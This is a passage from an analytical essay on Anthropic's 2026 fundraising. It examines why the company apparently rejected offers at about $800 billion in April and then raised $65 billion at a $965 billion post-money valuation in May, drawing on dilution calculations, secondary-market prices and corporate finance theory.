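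An $800 billion round would have raised the share price, so a recruit promised $1 million in stock would have received about 1,830 shares, compared with about 3,860 at the February price of $259.14. Giving out fewer shares is better for existing owners, but the recruit gains less if the company keeps growing.

Refusing the offers would not have preserved the old valuation for long. An appraiser in late April would have had to consider the offers themselves, the doubling of sales since February, and share trades that implied a valuation of $688 billion.

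The effect on Anthropic's accounts also looks small. Rolfes estimated that pay in shares could cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter at a $965 billion valuation. The gap between Anthropic's operating and adjusted results, which includes that pay, was about $1.1 billion in the first quarter, $1.2 billion in the second and $1.1 billion in the third (excluding the donation-matching charge). Some private companies record part of this cost only when they list, so the true cost may have been higher, but there is no sign of a jump after the May round.

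Disclosure is an even weaker objection to a private round. The SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to list in its S-1 any unregistered securities it sold in the previous three years and to file its important contracts as exhibits. Rijo counted 33 exhibits with Anthropic's public filing, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Anthropic could redact immaterial details that it treats as confidential, and it redacted several conversion prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

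An ordinary sale of shares for cash would have added little to that workload. Anthropic still signed the supplier deals in March and April, though they were far more complicated than a share sale.

It is harder to judge how much time a round would have taken from Anthropic's managers. Anthropic did not qualify for the SEC's lighter rules for smaller and "emerging growth" companies, so it needed three years of audited income statements, while many newly listed companies need only two. The S-1 also includes a letter from a former auditor, and changing auditors adds work. Even in October the finance team seems to have been stretched. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not equipped to produce full third-quarter statements within 26 days, and the company added them a week after the public filing.

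In mid-April the same staff would have been closing the first-quarter accounts and working on the draft S-1, so negotiating with several investors at once would have been a distraction. But they were almost certainly at least as busy in the weeks just before 1 June, when Anthropic found time for a much larger round.

### How a late round can help a listing

There is decent evidence that a private round can make an IPO go better. Cai, Lee and Sharma (2011), in *Underpricing of IPOs That Follow Private Placement*, compared companies that had sold shares privately before their IPOs with others in the same industry that listed in similar market conditions. The companies that had sold shares privately were significantly less underpriced. They also attracted more reputable banks, paid them lower fees and had more analysts following them afterwards. Cai and colleagues favour the explanation that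 IPO buyers know less about a company than its managers do, and a successful private sale reassures them that somebody has looked closely and was willing to pay.

The type of buyer also seems to matter. In *Public Market Players in the Private World*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2021) find less underpricing when institutions that normally invest in listed shares have bought in before the IPO. Venture capital firms want to sell their shares easily after a listing and often rely on star analysts to attract buyers, but they need the analysts less if large institutions already own and trade the stock.

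An improvement of one percentage point of the IPO price would be worth about $0.8 billion on Anthropic's 956.4 million new shares. But these results are averages for much smaller companies, and good companies may find it easier both to raise money privately and to list at a full price. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion from well-known investors in February, so the market would have learned less from another round in April than from a first one.

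Earlier investors may buy again when the company lists, which would make the IPO easier to fill. The $26 billion private sale in November is a partial example. Seven buyers paid the IPO price, and three of them, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had already agreed to invest in Anthropic. But all seven supply technology to the industry and have business reasons to support Anthropic, and part of Google's purchase fulfilled an earlier obligation.

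A late round also gives other investors and the banks a recent price to start from. For instance, Amazon raised the value of its non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter because of "observable changes in price" from Anthropic's funding rounds, according to its quarterly report, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of the Series H money is that Anthropic can postpone its listing. OpenAI put off its IPO until 2027, and Primack reported that it was seeking another $30 billion privately. Without the Series H money, Anthropic would have had only about $67 billion at the end of September, slightly less than its computing contracts alone would require over the following year. Sales would have paid most of those bills, but a bad IPO market would have been much more worrying. The company also arranged a credit line before the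 public filing, and in August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the credit line would exceed its target of roughly $10 billion.

Anthropic could have had most of these benefits from a round in April. Its listing plan therefore gave it reasons both to accept the offers and to refuse them, and it isn't obvious which were stronger.

### What the May round rules out

The timing is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic refused the offers because it was preparing to list. On 12 May the company was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion and had no signed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026). It announced the finished round on 28 May and submitted its draft S-1 four days later. An S-1 takes longer than that to prepare, so Anthropic must have been working on the filing and the funding round at the same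 time.

When Anthropic hired Wilson Sonsini in late 2025 to prepare for a listing, it was also in talks about a private round at a valuation above $300 billion, according to the opening of the Financial Times report quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public*. Those talks are consistent with the round it closed in February.

A private round in late May came closer to the IPO submission than one in mid-April would have, and was more likely to interrupt the process. This counts against the possibility that Anthropic turned down the April offers because its IPO was much further along than outsiders knew and had reached a delicate moment.

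### Whether Anthropic wanted one last round

A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible. Anthropic may have wanted one final round before the IPO, at a time and on terms it chose, and the April bidders were asking it to hold that round early. Silicon Canals described Series H as "widely expected" to be the company's last fundraising before a listing.

Anthropic had sensible reasons to want only one round. Raising money in both April and May would have meant setting two new prices within weeks, negotiating twice and reappraising employee stock each time. IPO investors might also have asked why the April investors had paid so much less. Closing the final round just before submitting the draft to the SEC meant Anthropic would not have to revise the description of its ownership during the review.

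Running its own process would also have let Anthropic choose among investors. A newly listed company does better when its shareholders don't all sell at the first chance, and the temptation to sell can be strong for those with large gains. At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more from the IPO, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

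The known events of April fit this version well enough, since Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic was weighing new offers by the 29th. But nobody at the company has described such a plan, and events would have looked much the same if Anthropic had held out for a better price and then hurried to finish before the draft was due.

The narrower version also doesn't explain why the April offers could not have become the last private round. Nothing in the IPO timetable made it better to close at the end of May than at the beginning. Anthropic could have invited other investors to compete with the first bidders, settled the terms it wanted and closed by early May. Its staff would then have had several weeks to finish the draft S-1 without also working on a funding round.

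But if Anthropic intended to hold only one more round, accepting a valuation of $800 billion would have meant giving up the chance to sell shares at a higher price later that spring. The draft was due around the start of June, which left Anthropic about six weeks to get a higher price. Waiting was worthwhile only if its managers expected investors to pay noticeably more by then.

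## Waiting for a higher price, and the round accepted in May

The first reports of offers valuing Anthropic at $800 billion appeared on 14 April, and by 29 April the company was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion. Waiting got it a better price, though the gain was smaller than the headline valuations suggest. It is also hard to show that Anthropic waited in order to get a better price.

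### From the first higher offers to a closed round

On 23 April Anthropic had still not agreed to a new round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026). Six days later Ghaffary, Mascarenhas and Ludlow (2026), in *Anthropic weighs funding offers at over $900 billion valuation, tops OpenAI*, reported that it had begun to weigh the higher offers but had accepted none. The article also described a "push by Anthropic to ramp up fundraising", whereas the reports from mid-April had described the push as coming from investors.

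| Date in 2026 | Amount | Reported valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 April | not reported | about $800 billion, unclear if pre-money | Anthropic resists |
| 29 April | not reported | over $900 billion, unclear if pre-money | Anthropic weighs offers |
| 12 May | at least $30 billion | over $900 billion pre-money | early talks |
| mid-May | $30 billion | $900 billion pre-money | main terms agreed |
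| 28 May | $65 billion | $900 billion pre-money, $965 billion post-money | round announced |

The mid-May row comes from a Financial Times report that Quartz (2026) summarised. Four investment firms, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, had agreed to lead the round, and Anthropic was still talking to others about the rest of the money.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had completed its Series H round and that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Each of the four lead investors put in more than $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Lead investors usually negotiate the price for everyone, but these four together may have supplied little more than $8 billion, or about an eighth of the total. Six more firms co-led the round, including GIC and Coatue, which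 had led Series G. The other investors included mutual fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

The total also included $15 billion that large cloud companies had previously committed, several billion of it from Google. That leaves about $50 billion from other investors, $20 billion more than the round's reported size two weeks before.

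The pre-money valuation stayed at $900 billion while the round grew. Anthropic could have used the extra demand to ask for a higher price, but it took more money instead. This suggests that by mid-May it wanted cash more than a slightly better valuation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because reopening the price with four firms that had already agreed to it would have been awkward.

A company can also get a high valuation by giving investors better terms. The basic terms that Forge lists show no sign of this, since they are the same for Series G and Series H. However, Forge's list might not show special protections for individual investors.

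### Whether $800 billion was low

The main outside evidence in mid-April was trading on Caplight, which implied a valuation of $688 billion and suggested that $800 billion was a generous price.

But The American Bazaar reported that the Caplight price had risen 75% in three months. At that pace, it would pass $800 billion in about three and a half weeks and $900 billion in a little over six. Someone at Anthropic who expected the trend to continue could have thought $800 billion was a fair price that day but still too low to accept.

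Much higher prices appeared almost at once. By 23 April, the chief executive of Forge put the implied valuation on its platform at around $1 trillion. The Next Web, summarising a Business Insider article, gives several other prices from people in the market:

- Glen Anderson of the broker Rainmaker Securities had just received an offer of shares at a $960 billion valuation.
- Jesse Leimgruber, who held Anthropic shares, said that a prominent growth fund had offered to buy at $1.05 trillion.
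- Ken Sawyer of the investment firm Saints Capital knew of a shareholder willing to sell at $1.15 trillion.

By July the implied valuation had reached $1.2 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*.

None of these prices shows what Anthropic could have charged for tens of billions of dollars of new stock. Some were only offers, which may never have led to a sale. Caplight's $688 billion and Forge's $1 trillion were published nine days apart, and the company is unlikely to have become 45% more valuable in that time. The two platforms were probably recording different trades, with too few on either to give a dependable price.

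A shortage of sellers makes the problem worse. If shareholders offer only $100 million of stock, and the keenest buyers pay a price that values the company at $1 trillion, that becomes the implied valuation. To sell $65 billion of stock, Anthropic would have to find 650 times as much money, including from investors who think $1 trillion is too much. Those investors have little influence on the secondary price, because they don't buy and betting against a private company's shares is difficult.

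Much evidence suggested that Anthropic's shares were scarce. Its employees had just sold fewer shares than investors wanted in the company's tender offer. Anderson said competing buyers were buying up shares within hours, and some people reportedly offered their homes as collateral. In July, brokers told Business Insider that almost nobody was selling. By contrast, sellers of OpenAI stock outnumbered buyers by five to one on Caplight in the first quarter, and in April OpenAI's implied valuation on Forge was only 3% above that of its latest funding round.

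Secondary prices can also be too low. Buyers get no board seat and may be unable to resell their shares for years, so they might pay more for new preferred stock from the company. Scarcity seems to have mattered more for Anthropic, since it sold its Series H shares five weeks later at a valuation 10% below $1 trillion.

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the IPO. This figure is more reliable because investors bought over $80 billion of stock at that price. But the IPO came seven months after the April offers, and the company had grown a great deal by then, so it could have been worth $800 billion in April and $1.5 trillion in November.

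Series H is the best test of whether the April offers were low, since it was large and came soon after them. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion pre-money, 12.5% more than the highest April offers, but announced run-rate revenue had risen 57%, from $30 billion to $47 billion. The pre-money valuation therefore fell from about 27 times run-rate revenue to 19. The April offers were low for the sales Anthropic was about to make, but not for those it had already announced.

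Sales growth alone could explain why the offers rose in April, which casts doubt on the idea that Anthropic drove up the price by refusing. The offers rose by about 12.5% between the reports of 14 and 29 April. Anthropic's run rate grew faster, by about 8% a week between 6 April and mid-May, or roughly 18% over two weeks.

### What waiting saved

New investors who put in $65 billion in April at $800 billion pre-money would have owned 65 ÷ 865, or 7.5%, of the company. If the $800 billion already included the new money, they would have owned 65 ÷ 800, or 8.1%. Investors in the May round got 65 ÷ 965, or 6.7%.

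| | If $800 billion was pre-money | If $800 billion was post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for $65 billion in April | 7.51% | 8.13% |
| Sold for $65 billion in May | 6.74% | 6.74% |
| Difference | 0.78 percentage points | 1.39 percentage points |
| Value at $1.5 trillion | about $12 billion | about $21 billion |

The $12 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the whole second quarter, but it looks much smaller when divided among the company's owners. Each would hold a stake only 0.8% larger than under the April price, so someone whose stake was worth $10 million would gain about $84,000.

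The $12 billion is probably too high if the April valuation was pre-money, because it doesn't account for the dilution of the extra 0.78% as Anthropic issued more shares before the IPO. The price per share also rose by less than the valuation between the two rounds because Anthropic's share count grew, partly from Amazon and Google buying about 58 million shares at the February price.

Counting shares deals with both problems. An $800 billion valuation worked out to about $546 a share in April, and Series H investors paid $589.01 in May, only 8% more. If the April bidders had included Amazon's and Google's new shares in their $800 billion, their price would have been about $525 a share, and the May price 12% higher. Raising $65 billion would have taken between 119 million and 124 million shares in April, compared with 110 million at the May price. By waiting, Anthropic issued 9 million to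 13.5 million fewer shares, worth roughly $7 billion to $11 billion at the IPO price, adjusted for the apparent ten-for-one split.

Anthropic also probably didn't sell all $65 billion at the new price. Bloomberg's reports and the S-1 suggest that the $15 billion from cloud companies went in at the February price, which would leave only $50 billion at the new one. Forge's list is hard to reconcile with this. Its four classes of Series H shares add up to almost exactly $65 billion, with $59.5 billion at the new price of $589.01 and $5.5 billion at the two much lower prices that seem to come from old convertible notes. If $50 billion is right, the saving in the last paragraph shrinks by almost a quarter, to between about $6 billion and $9 billion.

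Waiting cost Anthropic very little. At 4% interest, $65 billion earns about $0.3 billion in six weeks. Anthropic might have lost more if it had needed the money to buy computing power, but it still had about $64 billion of its own. The main drawback was the risk that the price would fall.

### How good the odds had to be

Suppose that in mid-April Anthropic's managers wanted to raise $65 billion and thought that, if they waited, the pre-money valuation would either rise to $900 billion or fall to $600 billion. If it fell, they would have to sell at that price, and new investors would get 65 ÷ 665, or 9.8%, of the company.

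Call the chance of a rise p. Waiting reduces expected dilution if

6.74% × p + 9.77% × (1 − p) < 7.51%

which is true when p is above about 74%. In other words, the managers would have needed to think a rise was about three times as likely as a fall. If $800 billion was a post-money figure, selling in April would have cost 8.1% of the company, and a 54% chance of a rise would have been enough.

But selling a larger percentage at a fair price doesn't make the owners poorer, so dilution is not quite the right thing to minimise. The following figures assume instead that the company's true value would follow the price. Owners who sell at $800 billion lose about $7.5 billion if the value then rises to $900 billion, and gain about $15 billion if it falls to $600 billion. Waiting is better for them if the chance of a rise is above two thirds, because at two thirds the expected valuation is exactly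 $800 billion.

| Valuation if the price falls | Chance of a rise needed to reduce expected dilution | Chance needed to leave owners richer on average |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | 56% | 50% |
| $600 billion | 74% | 67% |
| $400 billion | 89% | 80% |

The second column is always higher because dilution increases faster as the price falls. Going from $800 billion to $900 billion reduces dilution by 0.78 percentage points, but going from $800 billion to $700 billion increases it by 0.98.

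This gamble leaves out some of Anthropic's options. With $64 billion in the bank, the company could have refused to sell at $600 billion and waited for a recovery, or raised a smaller amount. The gamble also leaves out the risk that stalled sales would both lower the price and increase the company's need for outside money.

Whether a three-in-four chance was realistic depends mostly on sales. With run-rate revenue at $47 billion, an $800 billion valuation is 17 times sales, so the multiple investors would pay could have fallen by 36% before Anthropic got a worse price than in April. A fall that large within six weeks would have taken something like a market crash. The managers did not know that sales would reach $47 billion, but they had seen sales triple since December and could check them every day. On that evidence, waiting looks like a good bet, though a riskier one than it seems now.

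### What finance theory predicts

The best-known model of how companies decide when to sell shares if their managers know more than investors do comes from Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf's *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). In the model, managers act for the existing shareholders, know what the company is worth and need money for a profitable project. If investors undervalue the shares, selling them gives the new investors part of the company for less than it is worth. When that loss is bigger than the profit from the project, the managers turn down the money and give up the project.

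The condition is easy to write down with the letters used earlier. V is the pre-money valuation investors offer, M is the new money and W is what managers think the company is worth. Let b be the extra value that the company can create only by taking the money now. After a sale the company is worth W + M + b, and the existing owners hold V ÷ (V + M) of it. That is worth more to them than W if

b > M × (W − V) ÷ V

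If Anthropic's managers thought the company was worth $900 billion, selling $65 billion of shares at an $800 billion valuation made sense only if the money would create more than $8.1 billion of extra value. At a true value of $1 trillion, it would have to create more than $16.3 billion. A company with little cash may well meet that condition, because it loses the whole project if it refuses the money. Anthropic could pay for several more weeks of expansion with money it already had, so the extra value from selling shares right away was probably close to zero. Myers and Majluf call such spare funds financial slack, and argue that companies with enough of it don't have to sell undervalued shares.

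Anthropic's managers probably knew more than the bidders. They saw the latest sales, and they knew which models were coming and that the Amazon deal would soon ease the shortage of computing capacity. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on the day it announced Series H, just over a month after Opus 4.7. By then investors knew much of this too, because the Amazon deal was public and the press had reported run-rate revenue above $45 billion. Myers and Majluf advise companies to build up cash by selling shares when managers have little private information, which fits late May better than mid-April.

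Their theory fits less well with how much Anthropic sold. It says a company that thinks its shares are undervalued should use its own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. Anthropic roughly doubled its cash by selling shares. It may have been saving for the computing bills due in 2027, but it already had that reason to raise cash in April.

In *Market Timing and Capital Structure* (2002), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler consider whether managers try to sell shares when the price is high. They found that listed American companies that had raised money when their market value was high compared with their book value (roughly, assets minus debts in the accounts) had less debt, even a decade or more later. They take this as evidence that companies time their share sales and don't later undo the effects. Their theory requires only that managers believe they are good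 at timing these sales, even if they aren't.

Anthropic's decisions fit this version less well. The April price was more than double February's, which would tempt anyone who wanted to sell at a high. It was also higher relative to sales than the price Anthropic accepted in May. Market timing explains the refusal only if managers expected sales to grow so quickly that 27 times run-rate revenue was still cheap. That is plausible, but it would mean they knew something the bidders didn't, which is Myers and Majluf's explanation again.

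The rise in Anthropic's share price after May is a reason not to credit the company with too much foresight. At the IPO price, the shares it sold for $50 billion in Series H were worth about $70 billion. By this measure, its owners gave up about $20 billion by selling in May, more than they saved by not selling in April. Managers who foresaw this rise would have sold much less in May, or borrowed enough money to last until November.

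The higher price in May also doesn't prove that Anthropic was waiting for one. If it had refused because its finance team was busy or its board had not yet discussed a round, investors would presumably have offered the same $900 billion a few weeks later.

### Whether Anthropic had simply not decided to raise money

Anthropic may simply not have been looking for money in mid-April, so it would have had no reason to accept the offers or even to form a view on the price.

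The reported timing suggests that there may have been no funding round to join when the first offers arrived. According to Quartz's summary of a Financial Times report, investors began approaching Anthropic only in April, and by mid-May Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had been talking to possible participants for just two weeks. Organised talks would then have begun around the start of May, which fits Bloomberg's 29 April description of the plans as at a very early stage. Business Insider's "recent weeks" would put some of the first approaches a little earlier, perhaps in March.

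Such a delay would have been ordinary. Muppidi and colleagues credit Rao with steering the company through $60 billion of funding, and a finance chief with that much experience doesn't have to respond to every investor who calls.

But saying "it had not decided" doesn't explain why Anthropic started at the end of April and not in the middle. The company could move fast, since it went from the first organised talks to a finished $65 billion round in about four weeks. By the end of April the offers had gone up by about $100 billion, but Anthropic had also signed the Amazon contract, probably had a clearer picture of its first quarter, and had two weeks less to finish a private round before submitting its draft S-1.

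Anthropic might well have accepted an offer of $1 trillion on 14 April if it was holding out for a better price, but it would have refused if it wasn't ready to raise money. Nobody is known to have made such an offer. The closest thing to a test came two weeks later, when offers above $900 billion arrived and Anthropic began to consider them. This favours the price explanation only slightly, because the company may have become ready to raise money at about the same time for other reasons.

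In the first Bloomberg report, Mascarenhas and colleagues left open a later round and also wrote that it was unclear whether Anthropic would raise money at $800 billion. This hints that whether to raise money and whether to accept that price were separate questions, and that both were still open. If so, Rao did not need to be confident that the price would rise. Anthropic could wait a few more weeks with little downside, and each week it had more sales to show the next bidder.
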